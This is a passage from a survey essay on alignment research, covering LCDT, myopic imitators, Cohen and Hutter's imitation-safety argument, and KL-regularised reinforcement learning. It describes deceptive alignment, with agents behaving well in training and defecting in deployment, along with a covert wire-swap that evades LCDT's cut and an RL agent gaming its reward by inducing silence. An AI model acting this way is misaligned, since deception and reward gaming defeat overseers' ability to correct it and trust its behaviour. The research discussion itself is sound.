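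One reader felt a sense of doom about controlling AI systems by keeping them dumb in selected ways while they became more capable than us in others. The reader also pointed out that an agent can be sure of who it is and still be a problem, for example if it is sure that it lives in a simulation. A later commenter was more hopeful about reward-seeking models, arguing that policy-gradient training already encourages defection in prisoner's dilemmas and counterfactual muggings if training includes similar situations. The commenter still worried about anthropic uncertainty and self-modification.

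### Lonely causal decision theory

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Adam Shimi and Hubinger (2021) tried to design a decision theory that prevents deception. They thought defining deception itself would be nearly as hard as solving alignment, so they tried to rule out something broader that includes deception, as Hubinger had suggested in 2020. Under their theory, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), the agent has a causal model, a graph whose arrows show what influences what. Before choosing, the agent finds every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions, and cuts the last arrow in each path. It then picks the action with the best consequences in the modified graph.

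A two-round version of one of their test problems, with illustrative payoffs, shows how this works. The agent earns 1 for matching a person's choice of tea or coffee in round one, and 10 for matching it in round two. It knows that she will choose tea in round one. If it fails to match her in that round, she copies its round-two answer. Otherwise, she makes her second choice by flipping a coin.

```
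first answer   ---------->  first reward
first answer   --- CUT -->  her second choice  ---->  second reward
second answer  ---------->  her second choice
second answer  ---------->  second reward
```

An ordinary causal agent uses the whole graph. It expects 1 + 5 = 6 if it matches in round one and 0 + 10 = 10 if it misses on purpose, so it misses to control her later.

The LCDT agent believes that its first answer cannot affect her second choice, so it predicts that choice from a fixed guess about its own behaviour. If it guesses that it matches in round one 80% of the time, it values round two at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 regardless of what it does. Matching is then worth a total of 7 and missing is worth 6, so it matches. A different guess would change both totals by the same amount.

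Shimi and Hubinger also tested LCDT on a simple model of deception. The agent faces a training stage and then a deployment stage, but can't tell which one it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment earns 4. An agent that always defects gets 1, and one that defects half the time averages 1.5, so the agent does better if it sometimes gets through training without defecting.

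The LCDT agent believes that nothing it does in training can influence the overseer. It therefore sees no advantage in behaving well in training and an obvious benefit in defecting in deployment, so it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger consider this a success because the developers see the bad behaviour in training and can correct it. Hubinger said in the comments that the aim was an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training.

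The drawback is that an LCDT agent has a very strange view of the world. It can't ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe asking will have any effect. If a person's approval is its reward, it is indifferent between all its actions. It can still make long-term plans that don't rely on influencing agents. For example, it might take the first step towards building a paperclip factory if it expects its later self to carry on. Shimi and Hubinger thought preventing this would require restrictions on what the agent expects of itself, which they had not worked out.

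Joe Collman, the most persistent critic in the comments, asked what happens if the agent burns someone's kite. The agent has to believe that burning the kite won't change what its owner chooses to do, so it predicts that she will keep flying it after it is gone. Koen Holtman, who had designed agents that plan using deliberately false models of the world, pictured her miming kite flying with a string attached to nothing.

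Collman worried that such an agent would accept any amount of harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere, or delete itself to free disk space. Hubinger accepted this because the agent would do such things openly in training. Collman replied that he couldn't see how developers would then find a version that behaved well.

Collman also found a way around the cut. If someone is about to press one of two buttons, the agent can secretly swap the wires, which changes the effect of her decision without influencing the decision itself. Shimi answered that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap. Collman agreed, but noted that it would have no reason to reveal the swap either, and that after developers trained away the swaps they noticed, the ones they missed would remain.

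### Simulating HCH without influencing anyone

Shimi and Hubinger accepted these drawbacks because they wanted an LCDT agent to work out what HCH would answer and then give that answer. HCH consists entirely of agents, but the people in it are causes of HCH's answer, and the LCDT agent's output has no effect on them. LCDT therefore has no arrow to cut between the agent's output and its reward for matching. The agent can still use everything it knows about how these people influence one another.

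LCDT also removes an incentive for the agent to alter its internal model of HCH. An ordinary causal agent that can alter this model may make it always give the same answer, which is easier to match. An LCDT agent has no reason to do this because it believes it can't influence the modelled people.

Collman's strongest objection was to this use. To predict HCH accurately, the agent must run a computation that behaves like people answering questions. If that computation counts as containing agents, the LCDT agent will misjudge any change it makes to its own simulation, because it ignores every effect that passes through agents. If it doesn't count, the test for agents is too narrow, and a real person described in the same terms might not count either.

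Hubinger agreed that Collman's concern was real. He thought an LCDT agent would try to do the simulation without involving agents, which might be safer, but he acknowledged that doing this efficiently might be impossible. Neither of them resolved the problem, which is serious because simulation was the main reason to think an LCDT agent could be useful.

The guarantee also depends on someone labelling the agents correctly. If the model represents a person as a mass of interacting cells with no agent label, LCDT allows any manipulation of those cells. One reader described an agent that was sure it could never influence a person, but had found useful inputs to the biological neural network that was that person's brain. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a good world model would contain the concept of an agent. They also suggested teaching the system to copy the human habit of seeing agents everywhere,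 which would err towards cutting too many causal links.

Even correct labels would not stop every attack. Another reader described an outsider who runs a thousand copies of the LCDT agent and uses a very simple program to reward a particular action. The program isn't an agent, so the LCDT agent doesn't cut the link between its action and the reward. If it suspects it is one of the copies, it may take the rewarded action.

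### Hubinger and Yudkowsky on far-reaching plans

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, November 2021) proposed a complete plan that starts with a short-sighted agent. "Prosaic" here means using roughly today's machine learning methods. Researchers would first describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do whatever we need from advanced AI but never act deceptively. His best guess was agents that care only about their next action.

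Researchers would then build tools that can tell whether a non-deceptive model belongs to the class. They would use these tools to get a model into the class early in training, when it is still too weak to deceive, and develop a training procedure that keeps it there. The argument works like a proof by induction, so nobody has to examine a model that is already deceptive. Developers could then trust ordinary tests, because a model that looked right in them would not be pretending.

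Hubinger expected the recognition tools to be the hardest part, but Yudkowsky thought the plan failed at its first step. He compared it to the fable in which the mice agree to put a bell on the cat, and said the later steps were about all the neat things to do once the cat was wearing it.

He supposes that we need AI for a task big enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, such as designing a system of microscopic machines. The design is good only if the machines have the right effects over hours and days, so some process has to choose it for those effects. That process is far-sighted even if all its components are short-sighted, just as a computer can plan although its transistors contain no model of the future. TekhneMakre, a commenter, described this as a kind of conservation law. Plans with carefully chosen distant effects must come from reasoning about distant effects, and a system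 that can do such reasoning is dangerous by default. Yudkowsky endorsed the first claim, including the conclusion that a far-sighted assembly of short-sighted reasoners is a far-sighted reasoner.

Turner later added an argument for the same view. If one of two roads to a shop may be closed, a shopper who always gets there must choose a road based on which one is closed. A large plan that reliably succeeds must handle many such obstacles, and one of them may be the designers' attempt to shut the AI down.

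Hubinger agreed with the law but said that it didn't address his proposal. His model would reason about the distant future as much as imitation required. To imitate an engineer designing a bridge, it would have to work out which designs stay up, because the engineer would. But it would do this only to find the engineer's answer, and it would have no goal about whether the bridge was built. Hubinger thus distinguished using knowledge of consequences from having goals about them. A model whose only goal is to match HCH's output gains nothing by misleading its trainers, provided that HCH wouldn't mislead them and that the model doesn't make superrational bargains.

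Yudkowsky asked why such a model wouldn't try to acquire more computers in order to imitate better. Hubinger replied that the model's objective would cover only its own actions, and cited a proof by Turner that the general incentive to gain power disappears when goals are about histories of actions and observations rather than states of the world. Hubinger's answer requires the model's representation of its own output to stay stable, whatever else the model learns. He thought that any powerful agent's world model would make this fairly easy to specify.

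John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, guessed that Yudkowsky would say the far-sightedness had only moved into HCH, making HCH either the dangerous part or, more realistically, too weak. A commenter called dxu extended this objection on Yudkowsky's behalf, arguing that a close imitation of a powerful planner will include the planner's deception, while a looser one will lose the planning that made it worth imitating.

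Hubinger answered that developers should imitate something that doesn't deceive. He still thought HCH was probably safe, but agreed that it was probably too weak for a task like Yudkowsky's. A stronger target might be the hypothesis with the highest score, calculated by multiplying how plausible HCH judges it to be by how well it predicts the data. He believed that a short-sighted optimiser, unlike a far-sighted one, could safely pursue such a target, but he only sketched why.

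Yudkowsky also returned to his worry about inexact copies. Edouard Harris had described the hope as taking Bob, a clever and trustworthy man, and giving a copy of him a million years to think. Yudkowsky expected the world to end in some other way many years before anyone could make a faithful copy. He thought the copies available earlier would be imperfect, and would kill everyone if developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work.

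Hubinger called this a legitimate objection to plain imitative amplification. A model that only behaves like Bob has probably learned some other goal that happens to produce Bob-like behaviour, and he thought it might not be safe even to train. His plan depended on getting a model that really was trying to imitate, and it relied mostly on tools for looking inside the model rather than on the imitative loss alone.

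TekhneMakre doubted that a model could have imitation as its only aim, arguing that a machine built differently from the person it imitates must organise its own thinking and reason about distant effects to reproduce that person's behaviour, which brings it very close to malign strategic thinking. Hubinger replied that LCDT showed such an agent was possible, and that the hard part was keeping training from turning the model into something worse.

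Ngo asked why imitating HCH would be a more natural goal than obeying humans, since a model that has to do HCH's long-term planning anyway might adopt HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that this sort of failure was likely with imitation training alone. He said researchers could already build short-sighted optimisers if the optimisers didn't need to be competitive, whereas nobody could build one that obeyed humans at any level of ability. LCDT also showed that specifying myopia is at most as hard as specifying what an agent is. But he thought specifying agency took too much information, and he did not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT. Collman repeated his view that LCDT removes the bad incentives but is too broken to do anything useful.

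Hubinger is right that a system can reason about the future without having goals about it, and Yudkowsky's conservation law doesn't contradict this. But the plan also needs a target that is safe and strong enough, and a way to make training produce the right kind of imitator. Hubinger had proposals for both, but his critics could point to specific gaps in them.

### Counting the bits in an imitator

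Much of this argument was about whether a short-sighted imitator is "natural", meaning that training would readily find one. *How complex are myopic imitators* (2022), written under Hubinger's guidance, tried to make the question precise by comparing the lengths of myopic imitators with those of deceptive programs that fit the same data. It assumes that training picks at random among the programs that fit the data perfectly, and that each extra bit of length roughly halves a program's chance of being picked. A program that is 20 bits longer is therefore about a million times less likely to be picked.

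This requires a definition of myopia that applies to a program. Suppose the program generates several candidate outputs and then selects one. The post defines a decision point as a selection stage whose choice could become the final output, and calls the program myopic if none of its decision points selects directly for long-term consequences. The program can still simulate a human who chooses far-sightedly, because her choice is only information about what she would do. This restates Hubinger's distinction in terms of how the program works. The distinction becomes unclear if the program mixes candidate outputs with other information.

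The post also assumes that earlier training on general data has given the model a world model full of reusable functions. An imitator can then be very short, since it only has to call the function that predicts human responses and supply the person and the question. Frequently used functions get shorter names, as common words do in an efficient code. If a program makes mistakes on the training data, the model must memorise corrections, which add length.

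Writing about an algorithm online might therefore make a model more likely to run it, because a well-known algorithm can take fewer bits to specify. An algorithm made of four 15-bit names takes 60 bits to write out, but the model can refer to it with about 40 if it is among the trillion most notable things in the model's world. For this reason, the post kept its detailed comparison, including the deceptive programs, in a separate document and disguised the link so that automated crawlers wouldn't collect it.

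Myopic imitators usually did better than the alternatives in the comparison. One of the two best imitated the human directly, and sometimes lost because it couldn't exploit flaws in the training data. The other, also myopic, predicted what the training set would contain, but in some cases it generalised terribly to new situations. The post states confidently that its assumptions do not hold for current deep learning systems and presents the method as its main contribution, so its result is very weak evidence about what real training would produce.

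## 2019 to 2025: whether a powerful imitator of humans is safe

Hubinger's plan for a safe imitator depended on tools for checking which objective a model was actually pursuing. Cohen and Hutter are less worried. Their 2025 paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argues that a sufficiently advanced system trained by supervised learning to imitate humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction.

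Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. They conclude that anyone who predicts that such an imitator would cause extinction has to defend every step of that prediction. Their claim covers only extinction. A good imitator might still commit fraud or start wars, as people do.

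The paper answers six opposing arguments, which it restates in its own words because some of the originals are long and leave gaps.

### Agents hidden inside a predictor

In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that good prediction involves choosing what to think about. A system that imitates a mathematician can't simulate every neuron, so some part of it has to choose which lemmas to spend time on. That part's goal is to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with more computers and no one interfering, so that part might try to take control.

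Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal, and that a part of the imitator with this goal would have no reason to model its choices as affecting the world. All its past choices had no observed effect beyond changing the computation behind a prediction. It could explain this with a model in which its choices affect only that computation, or with one in which they also affect a physical computer on Earth. The second model is more complex because it must also describe how the choices affect the computer, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will settle on the first. A hardware fault could in principle let a computation affect the outside world, but engineers work hard to prevent such faults, and a system would have no reason to look for one if it had never seen one.

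An obvious objection is that anything that predicts people must already model the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model of the Earth includes only the choices the system actually makes. To choose, the system must also work out what would happen if it chose differently, and the laws of physics don't specify how to insert a hypothetical choice. This is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how much complexity the insertion adds, which may be very little for a model trained on a lot of text about computers and AI systems.

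In a related argument from 2023, Yudkowsky said that anything that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere, and that the part that has it may discover that controlling people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter respond that a planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. If the imitator works out how someone would order computers by email, its planner returns a list of keystrokes without sending an email. The planner would be dangerous if its task were to choose what to write to its own computer's memory, but imitating people doesn't require that. Developers may later connect the imitator to a real email account, but it will then send the emails it expects the person to send.

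The last argument of this kind is deceptive alignment. The 2019 paper that introduced the idea used reinforcement learning agents as its examples, so Cohen and Hutter had to construct their own version for imitators, in which an agent inside the imitating network does the deceiving.

Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, such an agent would arise only because it improved predictions, and it can do that without thinking of the world, or itself, as lasting beyond the next update. Second, training would gradually remove the agent. The network must have one part that computes what the human would do and another that decides whether to output that answer. During training, the second part always does, so training should replace it with a constant and use its parameters for something that improves accuracy. The agent can't easily prevent this, because choosing whether to output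 the answer gives it almost no control over how training adjusts thousands of parameters.

Even if the two parts share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the unused ability to fade, just as a network that can recognise both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognise music if it trained only on pictures. They are less confident in this argument than in the others because it depends on how engineers build the network.

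By 2023, Hubinger was fairly optimistic about prediction. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), he, Jermyn and colleagues judged that language model pretraining was relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents, partly because prediction is a simple objective. They still wanted interpretability tools to address the remaining risk.

### Wrong explanations of human behaviour

A predictor can also fail by finding the wrong explanation for its data. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) argued that human decisions come from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well will probably learn to plan, but is unlikely to learn exactly the right planning process. For example, the human might look only a certain distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the model learns a version without the limit. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered.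 He said that small mistakes might be harmless and that developers could restrict the model to kinds of program that don't plan.

In the discussion under *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, a reader suggested training the imitator against a judge, a second model that tries to tell the imitator apart from the human. If the imitator tried to seize the laboratory, even a fairly simple judge could tell that the human wouldn't have done that. Krueger didn't expect anyone to have a judge that good when it was needed.

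Cohen and Hutter address a stronger version of the worry, in which "achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator learns the former. They doubt that a system could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. Even very careful people don't take over the world to make sure they succeed. If all the recorded actions in some narrow situations happened to be optimal, a model that learned to optimise there would still have to act like a human everywhere else, which they call a "curiously cumbersome" account of the whole dataset. If a small change to the model would make it fit the data better, training will probably make that change.

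This argument works well against an imitator that conquers the world to finish a novel. It is less convincing against Krueger's own example. A project manager who plans to the end of the job and one who plans without any limit may act the same way on almost every recorded day, because neither has many options. The records can rule out the unlimited planner only where the two would act differently.

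In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story, a model that imitates text misreads the data in another way. It treats its recent outputs as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and it writes the continuation it predicts, in which the AI takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter think a model would make this mistake only if someone arranged it, as the makers of the program ChaosGPT did. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, and they would produce only a story even if their document were secretly connected to the internet.

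Hubinger's doubts in 2020 came from a strange argument by Christiano that a predictor's explanations of its data could contain treacherous agents. In the original 2016 version, the agents are a civilisation in another universe that broadcasts random data resembling important worlds, hoping that some predictor will treat the broadcast as a plausible explanation of its data. Christiano thought the argument might apply to real systems but was not certain.

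Cohen and Hutter respond that this explanation contains a shorter one. The civilisation has to draw its data from some distribution over important worlds, and a predictor can use that distribution directly, without the civilisation. Christiano had noted that specifying where in a universe the data come from takes a lot of information, which seems to leave room for a cleverer explanation, but the civilisation has to specify the same place and so saves nothing. Cohen and Hutter add that if the civilisation were the simpler explanation, we ought to believe it about our own experience.

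### What people would do if they could

The most direct criticism was of the basic case. When Grilo (2024) shared a draft of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that no human has ever taken control of humanity because no human has been able to. We have no data on what people would do with that ability, so we don't know what a faithful imitator would do with it. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe, but his reason was that he doubted imitation would make them very powerful.

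Grilo thought few people would want so much power, since someone with ten million dollars has little reason to take large risks to get ten trillion and would do better to invest in index funds. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted the ten trillion without others' consent, provided they could get and keep it. Grilo also expected there to be many imitators, which would limit what any one of them could do.

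Geoffrey Miller asked whom the system imitates, since some people want most of humanity dead. Grilo replied that such people can't afford to train leading models and that, by the time they can, others will have much stronger models.

Barnett's objection weakens only half of the basic case, because he too was fairly confident that the vast majority of people would refuse to cause extinction. But it shows that the case relies on extrapolation. An imitator with superhuman options would be in situations no human has faced, so its training data would contain no examples to copy. Christiano had similarly argued in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't match its target, the outcome depends on how it approximates that target.

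### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

An imitator can handle unfamiliar situations by handing them back to the human. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that does this and proved how it would behave. Earlier theory assumed that the environment resets after each attempt, but their imitator learns while it acts in an environment that never resets.

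The imitator starts with a list of models of the human, called the demonstrator, and weights each by how plausible it is. It updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it selects as top models those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of the model itself and all the models ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives that action. If the top models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

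Suppose an assistant that imitates the renovation manager finds damp behind the wall and has three models of him:

| | Weight | Call a plumber | Tile over it | Get a second opinion | Ask the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator with α = 0.2 (uses A and B) | | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
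| Imitator with α = 0.05 (uses all three) | | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A smaller α admits more models and makes the assistant more cautious. With α = 0.05, it never tiles over the damp on its own initiative, because one of the admitted models predicts that the manager never would.

In the researchers' toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator starts with about half a million models of her. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

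Let w be the weight that the true model of the demonstrator has at the start, θₜ the probability of asking at step t, and |𝒜| the number of possible actions. The main guarantees are

$$\Pr(\text{the true model is always a top model}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

The sum of the cubes is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely. The imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator is to take it, as long as the true model is among the top models. The demonstrator may also choose that action when asked, so the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θₜ times the demonstrator's, a factor that approaches 1 as questions become rare.

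Cohen and colleagues use this to bound the probability of any event, such as a disaster, over a fixed number of steps. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. But the bound is very loose. With only two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the bound over 1,000 steps falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰⁰. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the design is sound in principle than that any particular system would be safe.

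The proof also assumes that one of the models on the list is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues say is often unrealistic for human demonstrators. Developers must set α well below w without knowing w. The result about disasters requires that the environment respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Someone has to remain available to answer questions, and nobody has a practical way to run the full method on a large model.

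### Reinforcement learning on a short leash

Developers usually want more than imitation, so they take a model that predicts human text and train it further by reinforcement learning. To keep it from drifting too far, they penalise its divergence from the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

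Here β is the imitator and π is the new agent. If the imitator tiles over damp one time in twenty and the agent always does it, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. If the imitator does it one time in 22,000, the divergence is about 10. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from doing things the imitator would almost never do. If the imitator gives an action zero probability, the penalty for taking it is infinite.

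*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail even when the humans in the training data are completely trustworthy. Training makes the imitator give some probability to everything the humans do, but it doesn't stop the imitator from also giving a little to things they would never do. If the humans never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, an agent that matches the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans.

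Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. Take any hypothesis about how the humans behave. Another hypothesis states that they behave exactly like that until some event E happens and maximise the agent's reward afterwards. If this takes Δ more bits to write, it gets at least 2^−Δ as much weight. As long as E has never happened, the two hypotheses predict the same data, so no amount of past data can separate them. An agent can therefore wait for E, switch to maximising reward, and pay a one-off cost of roughly Δ bits. Up to a constant factor,

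$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, U is the reward to maximise, and d is a small constant. The remaining term is for a number that tells the program when it has found a good enough policy. If Δ is 30 bits, the imitator gives the second hypothesis at least a billionth of the first one's weight, and the agent can switch to it at a cost of only about 21 on the KL scale.

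The size of the training set does not appear in this formula. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

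This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger, in which they dismissed "human here, optimal there" as a cumbersome hypothesis. An imitator that gives such a hypothesis a billionth of its weight will almost never act on it, so the imitator alone may be safe. Reinforcement learning is dangerous because it searches for whatever earns reward and can increase that weight.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 for the whole conversation.

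The agents learned to say nothing, because the student tended to be silent if the teacher was, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half marks. Most of an agent's divergence from the imitator came at the start, when it had to establish the silence. After that, the imitator predicted more silence, so the agent could continue with almost no further divergence. With a divergence budget of 20, the agent also switched to single spacing to fit more replies into the 256 tokens. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the budget-20 agent's in 89% of comparisons and the budget-10 agent's in 85%.

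With a budget of 10, an agent can always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student saying "I didn't want to bother you". The agents were silent at least as often in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low divergence per token is not reassuring when the conversation is long.

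The experiment used only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had not learned well. It shows that an agent can in practice switch to a simple, inhuman habit with little penalty. It does not test whether dangerous reward-seeking plans are also simple, which the theorem requires.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator from 2021 as the reference. When the true model is among its top models, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the humans. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent must sometimes stop and ask, and its caution may reduce its superhuman ability. The researchers had no practical version to test. A group of separately trained models might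 approximate one, but they were reluctant to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible, without strong evidence that the group covers all the important possibilities.

### Asking a predictor for excellent work

A language model predicts text that could have come from many authors, and a prompt narrows down which one. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a purely predictive, myopic model and wanted to use prompts this way to get research from it.

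In their example, they asked GPT-3.5 for a solution to the alignment problem. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, it at least seemed to attempt a solution. Changing the supposed author improved the output, but nobody could tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

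A more capable model may take into account who could have written such a document. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to humans having just produced a full solution, and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance to a hidden AI having done so. Given a prompt in which the solution exists, the odds are then ten to one that an AI wrote it, so the model predicts the AI's text. An accurate prediction will include anything harmful that the AI would have inserted. A human author becomes less likely as users request better work.

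Cohen and Hutter's answer to Branwen does not apply here, because it relied on the author being human. The concern also does not depend on a hidden agent or a failure of training, since even a perfect predictor of the world's text would not perfectly imitate humans if some of that text had non-human authors.

Developers could instead ask for research from the future, when excellent work is more likely, but more powerful AI systems may also exist by then. Hubinger and colleagues did not choose between predicting the present and predicting the future. They favoured prompts that describe humans doing complex work in a world without advanced AI. Developers could label every training document with its date and source, so that a prompt could specify these details convincingly. They could also remove information from the training data that makes human authorship seem implausible, as long as the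 model doesn't just learn to predict the filtering. However, a prompt can only specify what the model would observe, such as a researcher's name on a document, and can't guarantee that the researcher wrote it.

### How far current agents are still imitators

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents held close to a purely predictive model. If that further training succeeded perfectly, the result would be

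$$\pi^*(x) \propto \beta(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where r(x) is the reward for output x and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent is still an imitator in the sense that it reweights outputs the original model might have produced. With a large λ, it changes little. With λ = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an output 22,000 times more likely relative to the others, and where the output came from matters much less than how well it scores.

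Hubinger and colleagues saw this kind of training as another way to condition a predictor, like a very detailed prompt. They were unsure whether that description remains the best one after developers train a model on human feedback. If it does, the model's step-by-step reasoning needs the same care as any other output, because it is only as trustworthy as the reasoner the model is predicting.

The constraint may also be weaker in practice than the formula suggests. Developers commonly apply a fixed penalty per token. When Cohen and colleagues tried this, the penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They had to build a hard limit into the network to make their experiment work.

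Cohen and Hutter's safety claim therefore covers a model trained only to imitate people, but not one that developers then train to get results. They want regulators to treat the two differently and to restrict systems trained to plan competently over the long term. Regulators would have to decide how much reinforcement learning moves a model that started as an imitator from the first group to the second.

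## 2021 to 2026: making decomposed and step-judged training capable

Developers add reinforcement learning to imitators mostly because a model that only copies people is limited by what people can do. Christiano designed amplification to raise that limit without rewarding long-run results, but several things can still limit a model, even if its network is large enough to copy its overseer. Some tasks can't be divided into parts that people can do separately, and even when they can, errors in the parts can ruin the final result. The model may also know things that nobody working on the parts knows, and the best method may be one that no human would propose.

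### Summarising a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested decomposition on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A person took over twelve hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one piece of the divided task took.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained, usually three levels above the passages. People first wrote examples for the model to copy. They then compared pairs of its summaries, and reinforcement learning trained it to produce the kind they preferred. Each summarising task was a separate episode, so the model earned no reward in one task for making a later summary look better.

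The researchers' main test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5, but many read like lists of events, and their average rating was well below that of the human summaries.

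Whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the individual pieces, because errors at each level became the input to the next. The training did little to catch these errors, since raters judged each summary against the text the model had received and did not penalize it for repeating a mistake from the level below. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters and models to consult the original book, but the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

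Other errors came from dividing the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A chapter summary may also leave out a clue that looks trivial until the end of a mystery, or the small details that together show a growing resentment. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model could learn where to divide a text, but doubted that this would solve every case.

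Training on the upper levels was also difficult. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last full-tree model was worse than the one before it. The researchers couldn't explain this or rule out a bug. One possible cause was that raters agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

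The project also compared imitation with approval on single passages, using a smaller model. The two were about equally useful for the first 5,000 to 10,000 examples, after which approval was better. A model that learned from 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one that imitated 20,000 written summaries, even though making a comparison took people about a third as long as writing a summary. This supports Hubinger's suggestion that approval may train models more efficiently because judging is easier than producing. Approval training also had a side effect. At one point, the reinforcement-trained model very often began its summaries by saying that some character "reflects".

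### Errors across a large tree

A book summary can be useful despite a few mistakes, but some tasks require every step to be correct. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of error, all 781 answers in the 2018 tree would be correct only about 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,600 attempts. Repeating the whole task is a poor remedy because error-free attempts would be so rare and nothing would identify them.

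It is much more effective to correct each answer before anyone uses it. One method is to keep asking fresh copies of the model the same question until one answer leads by k votes. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, s is the number of answers, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer (the worst case), then

$$P(\text{all right}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

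Another method is to use a checker to reject bad answers and then generate new ones. The table covers the case where the checker never rejects a right answer.

| Method, with p = 0.99 | Each accepted answer is right | All 781 are right |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 0.04% |
| Checker that catches 90% of errors | 99.9% | 45% |
| Checker that catches 99% of errors | 99.99% | 92% |
| Vote with a lead of 2 | 99.99% | 92% |
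| Vote with a lead of 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes about 2,400 calls instead of 781. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much larger trees need only slightly more votes per answer.

The calculation holds only if errors are independent and the right answer is the most common one. If the model gets a question right only 40% of the time, and all its wrong votes agree, voting until one answer leads by three reduces that to 23%. One such question is enough to make the whole tree fail more than three-quarters of the time. The manipulative inputs that worried Christiano would have this effect, because they mislead every copy in the same way.

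### A million moves without an error

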